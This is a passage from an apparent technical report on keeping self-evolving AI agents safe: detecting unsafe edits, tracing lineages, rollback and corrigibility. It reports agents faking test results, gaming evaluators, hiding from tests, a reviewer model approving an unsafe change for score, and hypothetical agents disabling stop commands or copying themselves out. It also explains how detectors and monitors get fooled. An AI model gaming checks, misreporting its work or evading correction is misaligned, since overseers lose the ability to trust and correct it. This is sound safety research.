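The lineage can show a reviewer where an odd instruction came from, which versions inherited it and what happened when they used it. Mao and colleagues use this kind of history in SafeEvolve, a safeguard added to an existing method for evolving skills. Whenever the method writes a skill, a language model reviews it along with its origin, revisions, earlier audits and results in use. This critic gives the skill a risk score and marks unsafe passages, which a second component may delete or narrow. If a task later ends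 in harm, SafeEvolve records the harm against every skill the agent retrieved for that task.

On the agent OpenClaw, SafeEvolve reduced harm in the new session from 21.3% of tasks (32 of 150) to 4.0% (6 of 150). With SecureClaw, an existing tool that hardens OpenClaw with fixed rules, harm occurred in 7 tasks, so the two stopped harm about equally well. They differed in what remained in the library, as the agent still retrieved an unsafe skill in 24.7% of tasks with SecureClaw and 8.7% with SafeEvolve.

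SafeEvolve also reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent completed in the new session, from 53.3% to 40.7%. A variant that tests each repaired skill on harmless tasks raised this to 52.0%, but the agent completed 8 harmful tasks instead of 6. Mao and colleagues tested the contribution of three components by removing each in turn. They did not remove the lineage, so it is unclear how much knowing a skill's history helped the critic.

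Examining each lineage separately can also reveal failures that an average hides. In the trading experiments with EvoPathBench, Lin and colleagues found that failures to retain earlier abilities were concentrated in a few evolution paths. An operator who plots only the average for the whole archive may miss a few lineages that deteriorate badly while the average rises.

Checking only the latest version can miss earlier unsafe changes, because a correct final program does not establish that the generations before it ran safely (*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, 2026). For example, an intermediate version may have lost a permission check that a later edit happened to restore. The final program would pass inspection even though earlier versions had acted without permission for several generations.

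A suspicious score can be caused by a different version from the one that received it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers, describes a program-repair system called GenProg that scored candidates by comparing their output with target files. After several generations, many perfect scores appeared at once. One candidate had deleted the target files, and because of how the test was written, every candidate scored after that got full marks. Comparing these programs with their parents would not have explained the scores. The cause was a program on a different branch, and finding it required a record of what each program had done as well as what it contained.

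### Repeating the same safety tests

An operator can also run the same safety tests on every generation and check whether the results get worse, without needing to understand the edit. The DGM's published safeguards include no such tests, and in 2025 there was little evidence on what the results would be.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for self-improvement that leads to unintended harm, which they called "misevolution", in agents that changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow. The models they tested are now old, so the rates of misevolution they reported are of historical interest, but the study remains the starting point for later work.

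Its best-known experiment used SE-Agent, a coding agent, with the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through SWE-bench tasks for three rounds and distilled strategies from its attempts. The researchers then tested it on RedCode-Gen, a set of requests for harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% without the strategies to 54.4% with them in its prompt, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with the strategies, it neither refused nor succeeded.

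The model's weights had not changed, and the strategies came from repairing ordinary Python projects. These two conditions alone can't show whether the content of the strategies weakened the refusals or any long block of coding advice would have. An instruction to treat the memories as reference material raised the refusal rate to 66.9%, recovering a little over a quarter of the loss.

A change to an agent's workflow had a similar effect. Shao and colleagues used a program called AFlow to optimise the workflow of a coding agent running on Qwen2.5-72B. The best version generated three answers independently and then combined them through a selection step. Refusals on RedCode-Gen fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although few reviewers would object to that edit. The selection step favoured detailed answers, and in one case it chose a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed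 a simulation of doing so.

The study also measured how quickly safety declined. Two small models that trained on tasks they had set themselves became gradually less safe over 200 steps. After every ten rounds of simulated conversation, the researchers gave ten test queries to a customer-service agent with a growing memory. Its results held steady until round 60, when they collapsed. The tests placed the change between rounds 50 and 60, but the researchers needed the logs to find the cause. In those rounds, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

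*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a risk report from February 2026, explains why a rewarded mistake can spread. Agents store the interactions that earned good feedback and later retrieve the ones most similar to the case at hand, so one rewarded mistake can guide every later case that resembles it.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) ran safety tests every 20 steps while agents learned in a simulated household. All their stored experience came from harmless tasks, yet the success rate of attacks rose sharply early on and did not return to its original level for any model. Operators therefore have to measure the baseline before the system first modifies itself. If they ran the first test after this rise, they would take the degraded level as normal.

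In SkillMisevo-Bench, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5% when Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones. This seems to conflict with the household study, but that study tested how agents responded to attacks, whereas the new session in SkillMisevo-Bench tested whether they did damage during harmless work. Harmless experience may make an agent easier to misuse without making it harmful to ordinary users, so safety tests should include both harmful requests and ordinary tasks.

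### Logs, tools and resources

An execution log can connect a change to its effect if the agent doesn't write the log. The DGM's model generated reports of tests that had never run. SkillMisevo avoids this problem because its environment, not the agent, saves the skill library, the skills retrieved and each update. An investigator can then see which skills a harmful run had loaded.

Monitoring which tools and resources an agent uses can reveal unauthorised access even when nobody understands the agent's new code. If the agent writes a tool for logging in to an outside server and uses it, a new destination will appear in the network log. Behaviour that has stopped is harder to notice. If an agent no longer asks before deleting files, the log will be missing confirmations, and a monitor needs a rule that checks that each deletion follows a confirmation.

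A monitor also detects only what affects the quantity it measures. Lehman and colleagues report that researchers limited the processor time of programs evolved by GenProg to stop runaway computation. Evolution produced programs that slept forever, which used no processor time and so never reached the limit.

Scanning each new tool for flaws also misses many failures. Shao and colleagues gave 25 pairs of tasks to agents running on eight models. The first task in each pair gave the agent a reason to build a tool, and the second was a more sensitive task where it could reuse that tool. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. The tool was unsafe in 34.5% of all cases. In another 31.0%, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, for example by skipping a security check beforehand, so even a perfect scan of the tools would have missed nearly half the failures.

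### Slow drift

Some changes are too small for any of these methods to detect one at a time. In the earlier illustration, an agent complies with its safety rules 1% less in each generation. If it starts at 95% compliance and each generation is tested on 200 cases, the true difference between a parent and its child is about one percentage point. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about two, so no single comparison would justify an alarm.

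Comparing each version with the original solves this particular problem, and is also the remedy for bio-creep at a gate. By the tenth generation, compliance has fallen to about 86%, nine points below the original, and that gap is roughly three times what chance typically produces.

Drift isn't always this steady. The survey of threats by Lin and colleagues cites work in which the decline looks manageable until it reaches a threshold and alignment collapses. So and colleagues show one way this can happen. Their assistant had four overlapping safeguards against using another person's credentials. It labelled each note with its owner, compared the credentials in its notes with the user's own, checked the account after login, and had a general rule to use only the user's credentials. With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, either of the first two was enough to keep misuse at or below 5%.

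Deleting one safeguard while another still worked caused new harm in 1.6% of test runs, compared with 42.2% for deletions that left the assistant unprotected. So and colleagues call the harmless-looking deletions "masked". A check of four risky tasks would detect a masked deletion about 6% of the time.

In one run, the system made three deletions in a row without visible new harm. The final version misused credentials in 2.5% of runs with DeepSeek, but in 57.5% with Qwen3-30B. The everyday danger is smaller than this difference suggests, because Qwen3-30B could complete only about 5% of the ordinary tasks, so an operator would have little reason to choose it. Two stronger models misused credentials in at most 5% of runs. Still, the system had lost protection, and no test of its current behaviour would have revealed the loss.

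Larger samples can help, but they require many runs. Distinguishing a harm rate of 0.8% from one of 2.5% takes about 700 runs of each version, according to calculations by So and colleagues. A better method is to remove each remaining safeguard in turn and see whether harm appears. If removing one causes harm, the system has no spare protection left.

The researchers used this method to decide which changes to adopt, but an operator can apply it to any stored version. Testing all four safeguards took 120 runs, 30 for each, which is about as many as an ordinary safety audit of one version. With Qwen3-30B, final versions chosen this way misused credentials in 4% of runs, compared with 21% for those chosen by ordinary audits. The method works only for safeguards that someone has listed, so it would not have found the new login instruction that GEPA wrote into the notes.

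### Why selection wears detectors out

A good detector can become less effective during a run even if nobody changes it. Charles Ofria met this problem while studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. According to Lehman and colleagues, he wanted to stop the organisms from evolving to replicate faster so that he could study another effect. After each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication speed in a separate test environment and eliminated the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

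Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognise them and stop replicating during the test. They replicated faster than before outside it.

Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones. This helped, but the organisms began to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then replicate faster. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage during normal operation and eliminating any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

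These organisms were tiny programs, unaware of the test. Mutation produced some that happened to pass, and those left descendants. The same can happen in a system like the DGM whenever a detector's result affects which versions reproduce.

The hit rate can fall quickly. Suppose 100 new unsafe versions arise in each generation, and the detector catches 90 and removes them from the archive. The other 10 have some feature that hides them from the detector. Each of these 10 leaves two children, which inherit both the unsafe change and the hiding feature.

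| Generation | New unsafe versions | Inherited unsafe versions | Caught | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 90 | 90% |
| 2 | 100 | 20 | 90 | 75% |
| 3 | 100 | 60 | 90 | 56% |
| 4 | 100 | 140 | 90 | 38% |

The detector still catches new faults as well as it did at the start, but a growing share of unsafe versions descend from ones it missed. Real inheritance is less reliable and archives don't grow without limit, so the decline would usually be slower. The decline would be faster if the unsafe change also raised the score.

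A language model may also recognise a test without any such evolution. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). A harness that evolves around such a model may not need to develop a way to tell tests from real use, because the model already has one.

The usual first defence against a system that learns to fool its detectors is to keep some detectors out of the score. The experiment in which the DGM removed its markers aimed to reduce faked tool use, so the detector's result was the score. An operator with such an aim has to score the fault, but can also run a second, different detector whose result the selection process never uses. If the score improves and the second detector still finds as many faults, the system has probably learned to satisfy the first detector.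 In the DGM experiment, an independent count of the tools that actually ran would have contradicted agent 114's perfect score.

Varying the tests makes them harder for a system to recognise, but Ofria's organisms got around that by behaving badly only part of the time. Repeated testing partly counters this. A version that misbehaves half the time has a 50% chance of passing one test, but only about a 0.1% chance of passing ten independent tests. A version that misbehaves once in a thousand runs would still have about a 99% chance of passing all ten.

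Operators can also hold some tests back and use them rarely. These tests become less effective with use, even if their results never enter the score. If an operator deletes every version that fails a held-back test and lets the run continue, any unsafe versions that remain are ones the test can't detect. It is better to treat a failure as a reason to stop the run and find the cause.

Ofria's final fix did affect selection, but it lasted because it measured the unwanted behaviour itself in the environment that mattered. Any organism that replicated faster there would show a faster replication rate. Operators can do the same for frequent, minor harms by measuring them in ordinary use. For severe harms, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, they still need proxy tests because they can't wait for the harm to happen before deciding that the agent is unsafe.

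### How many alarms are real

Even if a detector's hit rate stays the same, most of its alarms are false when unsafe changes are rare, as the earlier formula showed. The table uses the same hit rate of 90% and false alarm rate of 5% for 1,000 changes, 10 of them unsafe.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe changes | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Safe changes | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |
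| All changes | about 59 | about 941 | 1,000 |

The detector is useful even though only 9 of its 59 alarms are real, because it reduces the time needed for review. At 20 minutes per change, checking the alarms takes about 20 hours, while reading all 1,000 changes would take about 333 hours.

A second detector can reduce the number of flagged changes to review. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, running it on the 59 flagged changes leaves about 8 real alarms and 2 or 3 false ones. But the pair misses two unsafe changes instead of one. Assuming independence is also optimistic, particularly if both detectors are language models reading the same edit.

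Reviewers can also use the lineage to improve these odds. Once they have confirmed an unsafe change, versions descended from it are much more likely than others to be unsafe. If half of those descendants are unsafe, about 95% of the same detector's alarms on them will be real. It therefore makes sense to search the relatives of a confirmed case before the rest of the queue.

### When nobody acts on the alarm

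Mao and colleagues tested a version of SafeEvolve that still scored skills for risk but no longer retired those with strong evidence against them. The agent retrieved an unsafe skill in 17.3% of tasks in a new session, twice as often as with the full system, and the number of harmful tasks rose from 6 to 8. The rise in harm is too small to mean much, but the rise in retrieval shows that the agent kept using skills the system had already marked as dangerous.

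In an archive like that of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a flagged version can still become the parent of new versions unless someone removes it, and it is likely to if it scores well. The flag does leave a record of which version was unsafe and when someone could have known. That record will help an investigator decide later which descendants and past results to distrust.

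## Correction: putting the system back

By the time a reviewer confirms that an edit is unsafe, the version that introduced it may be several generations old. Its descendants have the edit too, and the run may still be producing more of them. A full correction takes seven steps:

1. Stop the run, so that no new version inherits the edit while people investigate.
2. Find the version in which the edit first appeared.
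3. Trace every descendant of that version, and every other version that copied something from one of them.
4. Quarantine or delete all of these versions.
5. Restore a trusted version and a trusted evaluator.
6. Close the route through which the edit entered.
7. Restart evolution and repeat the safety tests on later generations.

Developers of ordinary software can often just reinstall an earlier release, because a faulty release does not produce new ones. In an evolving system, this may not be enough, because any stored version, including a faulty one, can become the parent of new versions. Few published systems support even rollback, the simplest kind of reversal. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found it in only 27 of 435 works.

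To stop the run, the operator has to stop everything that can still write to the system, such as scheduled jobs and versions still being built. The DGM built two new versions at a time on SWE-bench and four on Polyglot. If the operator lists the descendants before those builds finish, a new one can join the archive without appearing on the list.

### Finding where the edit entered

If a test reliably shows the fault, the operator can search a lineage by halving it. They test the middle version, and the result shows which half to search next. In a lineage of 32 generations, five tests are enough.

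The search assumes that a single edit caused the fault, which is not true of the masked deletions described earlier. An assistant might lose one of two overlapping safeguards at generation 10 and the other at generation 15, and do visible harm only after the second loss. A search for the harm would lead to generation 15, and the operator would restore generation 14, which is already missing a safeguard. Checking for each safeguard separately is safer.

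An operator can also blame the wrong component. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which corrupted shared memory looked like a misaligned model. Someone who made that mistake might retrain the model, leave the memory corrupted, and see the fault return.

Good records make the search much easier. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) used the DGM's published logs to recover each agent's parent, the goal set for its edit, the text of the proposal and the result on every task. An investigator can use these to see what changed at each generation and what prompted the change.

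### Tracing the edit through a small tree

Consider an archive of ten versions, in which the unsafe edit entered at version 3:

```
0
├── 1
│   ├── 3   (unsafe edit enters here)
│   │   ├── 5
│   │   │   └── 8
│   │   └── 6
│   └── 4
│       └── 7
│           └── 9   (also copies a tool from 5)
└── 2
```

The operator starts a removal list with version 3. They add every version that has a parent on the list or copied something from a listed version, and repeat until nothing new qualifies. The first pass adds 5 and 6. The second adds 8, which is a child of 5, and 9, which took a tool from 5. A third pass adds nothing, so versions 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9 must be removed, while 0, 1, 2, 4 and 7 can stay.

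Version 9 is easy to miss because all its ancestors are clean, so an operator who checked only the record of parents would clear it. The copied tool may be harmless, in which case removing version 9 was unnecessary. The operator could also rebuild version 9 from version 7 without the tool. But version 9 should not produce descendants until someone has checked the tool.

Chen and colleagues recommend quarantining the affected material and recording its lineage before deleting anything, because deletion can destroy evidence that investigators need. A quarantined version stays in storage but cannot run, become a parent or have its code reused in other versions. In a system like Hyperagents, whose meta agent can read earlier versions, the quarantine also has to block reading, because the meta agent could otherwise copy the unsafe edit into a new version.

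Copying across branches is a practical problem wherever agents share tools or skills. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *EVOMAL* that, with three of six models, harmful skills persisted after the originals were gone because the agents had made their own copies. Chen and colleagues cite another study in which 80.0% of attacks carried by a skill still worked after the researchers deleted the record from which the agent had derived the skill.

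The search therefore has to cover more than code. Wei and colleagues include derived skills, memory and caches, and Chen and colleagues add summaries, search indexes, permissions and stored plans. In the small tree, each version keeps its own memory. If all ten versions shared one memory, version 5 could have saved a note that confirmations are unnecessary, and version 7 could have read it. The operator would then have to find the note and check every version that had used it.

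### Why the latest good version is not enough

The latest clean version in the tree is version 7. An operator could put it back into service within minutes, and users would no longer encounter the unsafe behaviour. But versions 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9 would still be in the archive. Zhang and colleagues designed the DGM so that every version in the archive has some chance of becoming a parent.

Suppose one unsafe version stays in the archive and has a 2% chance of selection in each round, as it would among 50 equally weighted versions. The chance that the system selects it at least once in 80 rounds is

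$$1-0.98^{80}\approx 0.80$$

If five unsafe versions remain, each with a 2% chance, the system is almost certain to select at least one of them (99.98%).

The danger is greater in a small archive. If all ten versions in the tree have the same score, their weights under the DGM's formula depend only on how many working children they have. The five unsafe versions have a 59% chance of supplying the next parent. Deleting only version 3, where the edit entered, reduces this to 57%. Deleting 3, 5, 6 and 8 but missing 9 leaves a 27% chance that 9 is the next parent, if the other versions' child counts stay the same. The formula favours versions with few children, and an edit that is still spreading will have reached many such versions.

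As with agent 114, even a clean archive can produce the same edit again. On SWE-bench, the DGM sometimes draws the goal of an edit from a short list of standing requests, so version 1 could again receive the request that led to version 3. For example, if at least 10% of a parent's tasks ended without any code change, there is a 25% chance that its next goal will be to fix that problem.

Closing the route means changing whatever allowed the edit. This might involve moving the edited component into the fixed part of the system (as with the marker code), correcting the task, narrowing a permission or adding a test at the admission gate. If none of these is possible, the operator should expect the edit to happen again and set up a detector for it.

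### Restoring everything the version depends on

An old version may not work if the rest of the system has changed. Suppose version 7 of an agent stores its notes as plain text, and a later version converts them to a database. Restoring only the code of version 7 would leave the agent unable to read its notes.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists what a complete recovery package may need: the old configuration, the versions of tools and outside interfaces, the settings that turn features on and direct requests, a list of the memory formats the old version can read, and any steps needed to convert data back. If a change affects persistent memory, the operator needs either a snapshot from before the change or a conversion that works in both directions.

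The paper also recommends testing the rollback procedure in advance. One way is to plant a harmless edit, let it spread for a few generations and then try to remove it. Because the operator planted the edit, they can find out how many of its descendants the procedure caught and how long it took. If the procedure finds only eight of ten descendants, the operator learns of the gap before having to remove a harmful edit.

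The evaluator has to be trustworthy before anyone uses it to choose a version to restore. If the unsafe edit damaged the scoring, even clean versions may have wrong scores. For example, one GenProg program deleted the target files, and later candidates got full marks. After damage like this, the operator has to restore the scoring code and test data and score the surviving versions again.

More data will not compensate for a biased evaluator. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* simulated campaigns in which a system used an overly optimistic evaluator to consider ten updates. A naive adoption rule caused harm in none of 3,000 campaigns when the optimism was 0.10 on the paper's scale, but in 2,997 when it was 0.25. Using 16 times as many samples did not change either figure.

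### Repair by further evolution

An operator can also let the system keep evolving until the fault is gone, rather than restore an earlier version. This is a form of rollforward, and it might keep the useful changes made since the unsafe edit. Roesner and Kohno tested it on a modified DGM, Hyperagents and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which improves along a single lineage by editing the best version so far.

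The experiment began with one contaminated version of each system. When these versions wrote code to fetch web pages, they switched off the check that a site is genuine, which would let an attacker intercept the connection. Each version then evolved for another four to ten generations under four separate conditions. One kept the contaminated tasks as a control, one used clean tasks, one used a general security benchmark with an added task for this type of flaw, and one used tests designed to penalise this flaw. Each agent then solved ten new tasks three times. The table shows how many of the 30 solutions were still unsafe.

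| System | Contaminated tasks | Clean tasks | General security tests | Tests for the known fault | Faulty part after the tests for the known fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified DGM, with Qwen3.5-397B | 29 | 28 | 27 | 8 | Still there, beside a safe alternative |
| SICA, with Qwen3.5-397B | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | Still there, but limited to certain cases |
| Hyperagents, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 | 30 | 30 | 0 | Removed |

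Clean tasks did almost nothing to remove the fault. Code that skips the check still fetches the page, so an unsafe solution scores as well as a safe one and selection does not favor safe code. An edit could have removed the fault by chance, but none did.

The failure of the general security benchmark is more worrying, because an operator who suspected contamination without knowing its form would probably try something similar. The added task did not always trigger the fault. In the DGM run, the unrepaired agent passed the task about half the time, so the benchmark put little pressure on the system to change.

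Tests for the known fault worked much better, but only Hyperagents deleted the faulty instruction. SICA rewrote its instruction to apply in fewer cases, so a later edit could widen it again. The DGM built a safe tool but kept the unsafe one and still used it in 8 of 30 solutions. More generations might have improved these results.

The experiment followed only one contaminated version of each system, and the systems did not all use the same model. The DGM result comes from a version with a changed internal prompt, so it may not apply to the original. Even a result of 0 in 30 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%, and the 30 solutions came from only ten tasks.

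Still, the results favour rollback when a clean version exists. Roesner and Kohno had to know what the fault was to write tests that removed it. An operator with that knowledge can usually look for the faulty tool or instruction and trace it through the lineage. Copying back a stored version also costs almost nothing, whereas ten more generations of the DGM would cost about $2,750 at the 2025 run's average of about $275 an iteration.

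Further evolution makes more sense when no clean version survives, or when the fault is spread through so much code that nobody can separate it from useful changes. In either case, the operator should inspect the result for the faulty part as well as test its behaviour. After a rollback, the operator can still use the same tests at the admission gate to reject the known fault if it reappears.

### When a reviewer blocks the repair

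Some systems have a chance to correct a fault themselves, because a model reviews each proposed change. SICA sends its proposals to three language models with different instructions. In Roesner and Kohno's runs with Qwen3.5-397B, all three endorsed the unsafe instruction, raising objections about complexity and testing but not security.

In the run with Sonnet 4.5, the agent responsible for improving the system identified the instruction as a security problem and proposed limiting it to the cases that needed it. The review committee asked only for simpler wording, and the unsafe instruction remained unchanged in the final version.

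Roesner and Kohno then added a fourth reviewer, instructed to veto any proposal with a security problem. In the first generation, it approved the unsafe change on the grounds that the change applied only to test environments and that the agent would fail its tests without it. Half the solutions to new tasks were then unsafe. In the next generation, the same reviewer objected that the proposal gave up security for a better score, and all the solutions became safe.

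This was a single experiment, but it shows that pressure to score well can affect the reviewer as well as the agent. A repair that lowers the score is especially vulnerable to this pressure, so the operator should be able to impose it directly, without approval from the system's own review process.

### Testing again after evolution resumes

A restored system may pass every test on its first day because a remaining fault has not yet spread. Chen and colleagues therefore propose that operators let the system keep evolving for a stated number of updates and then repeat a fixed set of safety tests.

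A short trial can show that the restored version works, but it is weak evidence that the archive contains no unsafe versions. If the operator missed one unsafe version and the system has a 2% chance of selecting it in each round of updates, there is only an 18% chance that the system will select it within ten rounds. It would take 149 rounds to reach 95%.

If the fault returns, the lineage can show what went wrong. A link to a removed version means that the tracing missed a copy or a descendant. If there is no link, the system may have produced the fault again independently, which suggests that the fault can still arise the way it first did. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting these cases separately and stating when the lineage is unknown.

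Current benchmarks provide little evidence about rollback. Of the twelve groups of evaluations that Chen and colleagues compared, none directly tested it throughout and only two provided partial evidence. Most tested whether an unsafe item became active or caused harm. A safeguard can therefore perform impressively at blocking attacks without any evidence that it can restore a damaged system.

### What a rollback cannot undo

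Restoring an earlier version changes what the system will do next, but it does not recall a message, recover money or make leaked data secret again. An operator can send a correction, request a refund or replace a stolen password, but these are new actions that may fail, and some leaked data, such as a medical history, cannot be replaced.

A local rollback also doesn't remove copies elsewhere. If another team has installed version 5, deleting it from the archive leaves that team's copy running. Wei and colleagues say that an organisation then has to identify everyone who uses the affected version, withdraw it, restore the work that depends on it and investigate any unauthorised actions. This is possible only if someone recorded where each version went.

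Restoring a system does not undo the harm it has already done to someone's body or legal rights. Wei and colleagues point out that restoring a robot's software will improve its commands but cannot reverse an injury, and that restoring a clinical system cannot bring back a missed opportunity for treatment. Someone wrongly refused a public benefit needs a new decision and perhaps compensation, even if the faulty rule is gone.

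A rollback can also cause new harm. Suppose an agent sends a payment and crashes before recording it. If the operator restores the state from before the payment, the agent sees an unpaid bill and may pay it again. *Always-On Agents* explains that the restored agent may word its request slightly differently, so the payment service treats it as new. Restoring an old snapshot may also give back a permission that someone has since revoked.

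The record of outside actions and the current list of permissions must survive a rollback. The restored agent should read the stored result of a completed payment instead of sending another request. Revocations made since the snapshot should still apply.

Chen and colleagues describe AID-Guard, a system that keeps one record for each authorised action from approval to its outcome. If the outcome is unclear, it holds the authorisation and allows another attempt only after establishing that the first had no effect and can no longer take effect. In ten tests of crash recovery with the payment service Stripe, its developers saw no duplicate payments. In a separate test on harmless tasks, however, its strictest setting lowered the completion rate by 43.8 percentage points with a DeepSeek model and 35.4 with a Qwen model.

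Some effects cannot be undone, so operators should address them before putting a new version into use. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* recommends identifying irreversible actions in advance and applying stricter controls to them. An operator might let a new version draft emails but require a person to send them, or limit how much it can spend in a day.

### What a claim of recovery should say

"The system has been restored" can mean anything from replacing one prompt to checking every descendant and every outside effect. Chen and colleagues argue that an operator who claims recovery should state which descendants they repaired and tested, which they could not reach, and what remains uncertain.

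For the small tree, an adequate claim might be that the operator removed versions 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9, restored version 7 and found no unsafe behaviour in 150 further rounds. The operator would add that one outside team had installed version 5 and had not replied, and that the agent had sent 14 emails that nobody could retract. This is less reassuring than "restored", but everyone affected would know what they still have to do.

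The scope also determines what a percentage means. An operator who finds five affected versions and removes all five has removed 100% of the versions found, even if a sixth remains undetected. Chen and colleagues note that recovery is harder to establish than an attack for a similar reason. One successful attempt proves that an attack works, but a recovery has to cover every place the unsafe change could return from.

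They recommend a report that lists the places and descendants checked, the tests used, anything the investigators could not inspect, and any remaining traces. Users should be able to dispute the result and reopen the investigation. For example, a user whose assistant keeps acting on a deleted preference may have found a copy the operator missed.

Even a successful repair may be narrow. SafeEvolve, the safeguard for evolving skills, retires skills that have strong evidence against them, and agents did not retrieve a retired skill again in the runs that tested this. Chen and colleagues accept this as evidence that SafeEvolve can withdraw a skill from use, but not as evidence of a full recovery, because the tests did not check everything derived from the retired skills.

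### A system that cannot block its own reversal

Every step of the procedure works only if the system has not blocked it. A self-modifying agent with enough access could delete the stored versions, alter the lineage, disable the stop command or create a scheduled job that reinstalls the unsafe edit. An agent told to save disk space might delete old versions because they look like clutter, without intending to resist correction.

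The most dependable approach is to keep the means of correction in the fixed part of the system, where the agent has no permission to change the archive, the lineage, the stop command or the program that restores a version. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part of the system that can evaluate and halt the rest. For robots, Wei and colleagues recommend keeping emergency stops and limits on force and speed outside the code that evolves.

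Selection can still favour versions that are harder to stop. Suppose versions A and B each attempt 60 tasks and solve half of those they finish. An operator stops A during six tasks because it is about to do something risky. B takes the same risks but acts too quickly for the operator to step in. If stopped tasks count as failures, A scores 45% (27 of 60) and B scores 50% (30 of 60). Under the DGM's formula, B is then about 32% more likely than A to become a parent if both have the same number of children.

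In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong addressed this problem for agents that learn from rewards by introducing the idea of safe interruptibility. Roughly, an agent is safely interruptible if interruptions do not change the behaviour it eventually learns, so it learns neither to avoid them nor to seek them. They showed that Q-learning, a common learning method, already has this property under suitable conditions, because it judges an action by the best action that could follow, not by what the agent did next when interrupted. Another method, Sarsa, learns from the action that did follow, so it needs an adjustment to be safely interruptible.

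In the example, the evaluator could leave stopped tasks out of the score. A would then score 27 of 54, or 50%, and would not be penalized for being easy to stop. But a version could then raise its score by provoking a stop on difficult tasks, so the operator also needs to monitor how often each version is stopped and on which tasks.

Corrigibility is the broader idea that a system should cooperate when its developers try to correct it, even if its current goals give it a reason to resist. Nate Soares and three co-authors set out the main requirements in 2015. The system should tolerate or assist attempts to change it or shut it down, should not deceive or manipulate its developers, and should repair broken safety measures or report them. It should also preserve these properties when it modifies itself and in any new system it creates.

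Preserving corrigibility is the hardest requirement to meet in an evolving system, because any new generation could lose it. Soares and his co-authors examined several ways to give an agent goals that would make it accept shutdown, and found that none met all their criteria. An operator can test whether each new version still responds to standard corrections, as the gate Wang and colleagues proposed would, but a version might pass and later resist a different correction.

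A fixed stop command and a protected archive work without the agent's cooperation, as long as the agent stays within their reach. If it can copy itself to an outside server or persuade an operator not to act, the outcome depends on whether it accepts correction. The more access an agent has to networks and people, the less its operators can rely on these safeguards alone to reverse a change.

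## How the three categories work together

A protected stop command only helps if someone decides to use it, and that person first needs an alarm to alert them to the problem. The alarm takes time to go off, and until then only preventive barriers limit what an unsafe version of the system can do. An operator can therefore have a good safeguard in each category and still fail, either because the safeguards take too long when they act one after another or because a single fault disables all three.

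### Whether the response comes in time

In 1999 the security writer Winn Schwartau proposed a simple test for any defence:

$$P > D + R$$

$P$ is how long the protection holds, $D$ is how long detection takes, and $R$ is how long the response takes. In Schwartau's example of a jewellery store, $P$ is zero if the window breaks at once. If the alarm then takes one second and the police take two minutes, the robbers have 121 seconds before the police arrive. A window that withstood hammers for three minutes would save the jewels without a faster alarm or faster police.

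In the DGM, the first harm from an unsafe edit is that another version inherits it. The main run produced 80 versions in about two weeks, so someone who reviews the lineage once a week may find a fault 40 versions late. Some of those 40 won't have inherited the fault, but even with a 2% chance of selection in each draw, the faulty version has probably been chosen as a parent by then.

The operator can satisfy Schwartau's rule, without reading any faster, by barring each new version from becoming a parent until someone has reviewed it. At 20 minutes per version, all 80 reviews would take about 27 hours, which one person could manage in two weeks. Meanwhile, the system would draw its parents from older versions and lose some speed.

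This stops working if versions arrive much faster. Zhang and colleagues warn that systems like Hyperagents may evolve faster than people can oversee them. They say their experiments do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement, but even without it, an operator with more computers could overwhelm the reviewers. At one version an hour, reading every edit would take 112 hours every two weeks, which is more than a full-time reviewer works.

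Anthropic is trying a similar delay on a much larger scale. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the company announced on November 30, 2026 that it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to improve its successors. Two weeks may be enough to find a fault that shows up in a standard test, but is probably too short to find one that appears only after months of use.

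Real delays vary, so an operator can only estimate the chance of responding in time. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) gives a formula for it. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) assumes that harm and detection each arrive at random, at constant average rates $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, and that stopping the harm takes a further fixed time $m$. The chance that the response comes first is

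$$\frac{\gamma}{\alpha+\gamma}\,e^{-\alpha m}$$

A faster detector brings the fraction closer to 1 but leaves the second factor unchanged. If harm takes an hour on average and the response also takes an hour, the operator has only a 37% chance of stopping the harm in time, even with an instant alarm. The paper calls stopping it in time "prevention". Under this report's definitions, it is detection followed by a timely response, because the unsafe behaviour has already begun and the outcome depends on chance.

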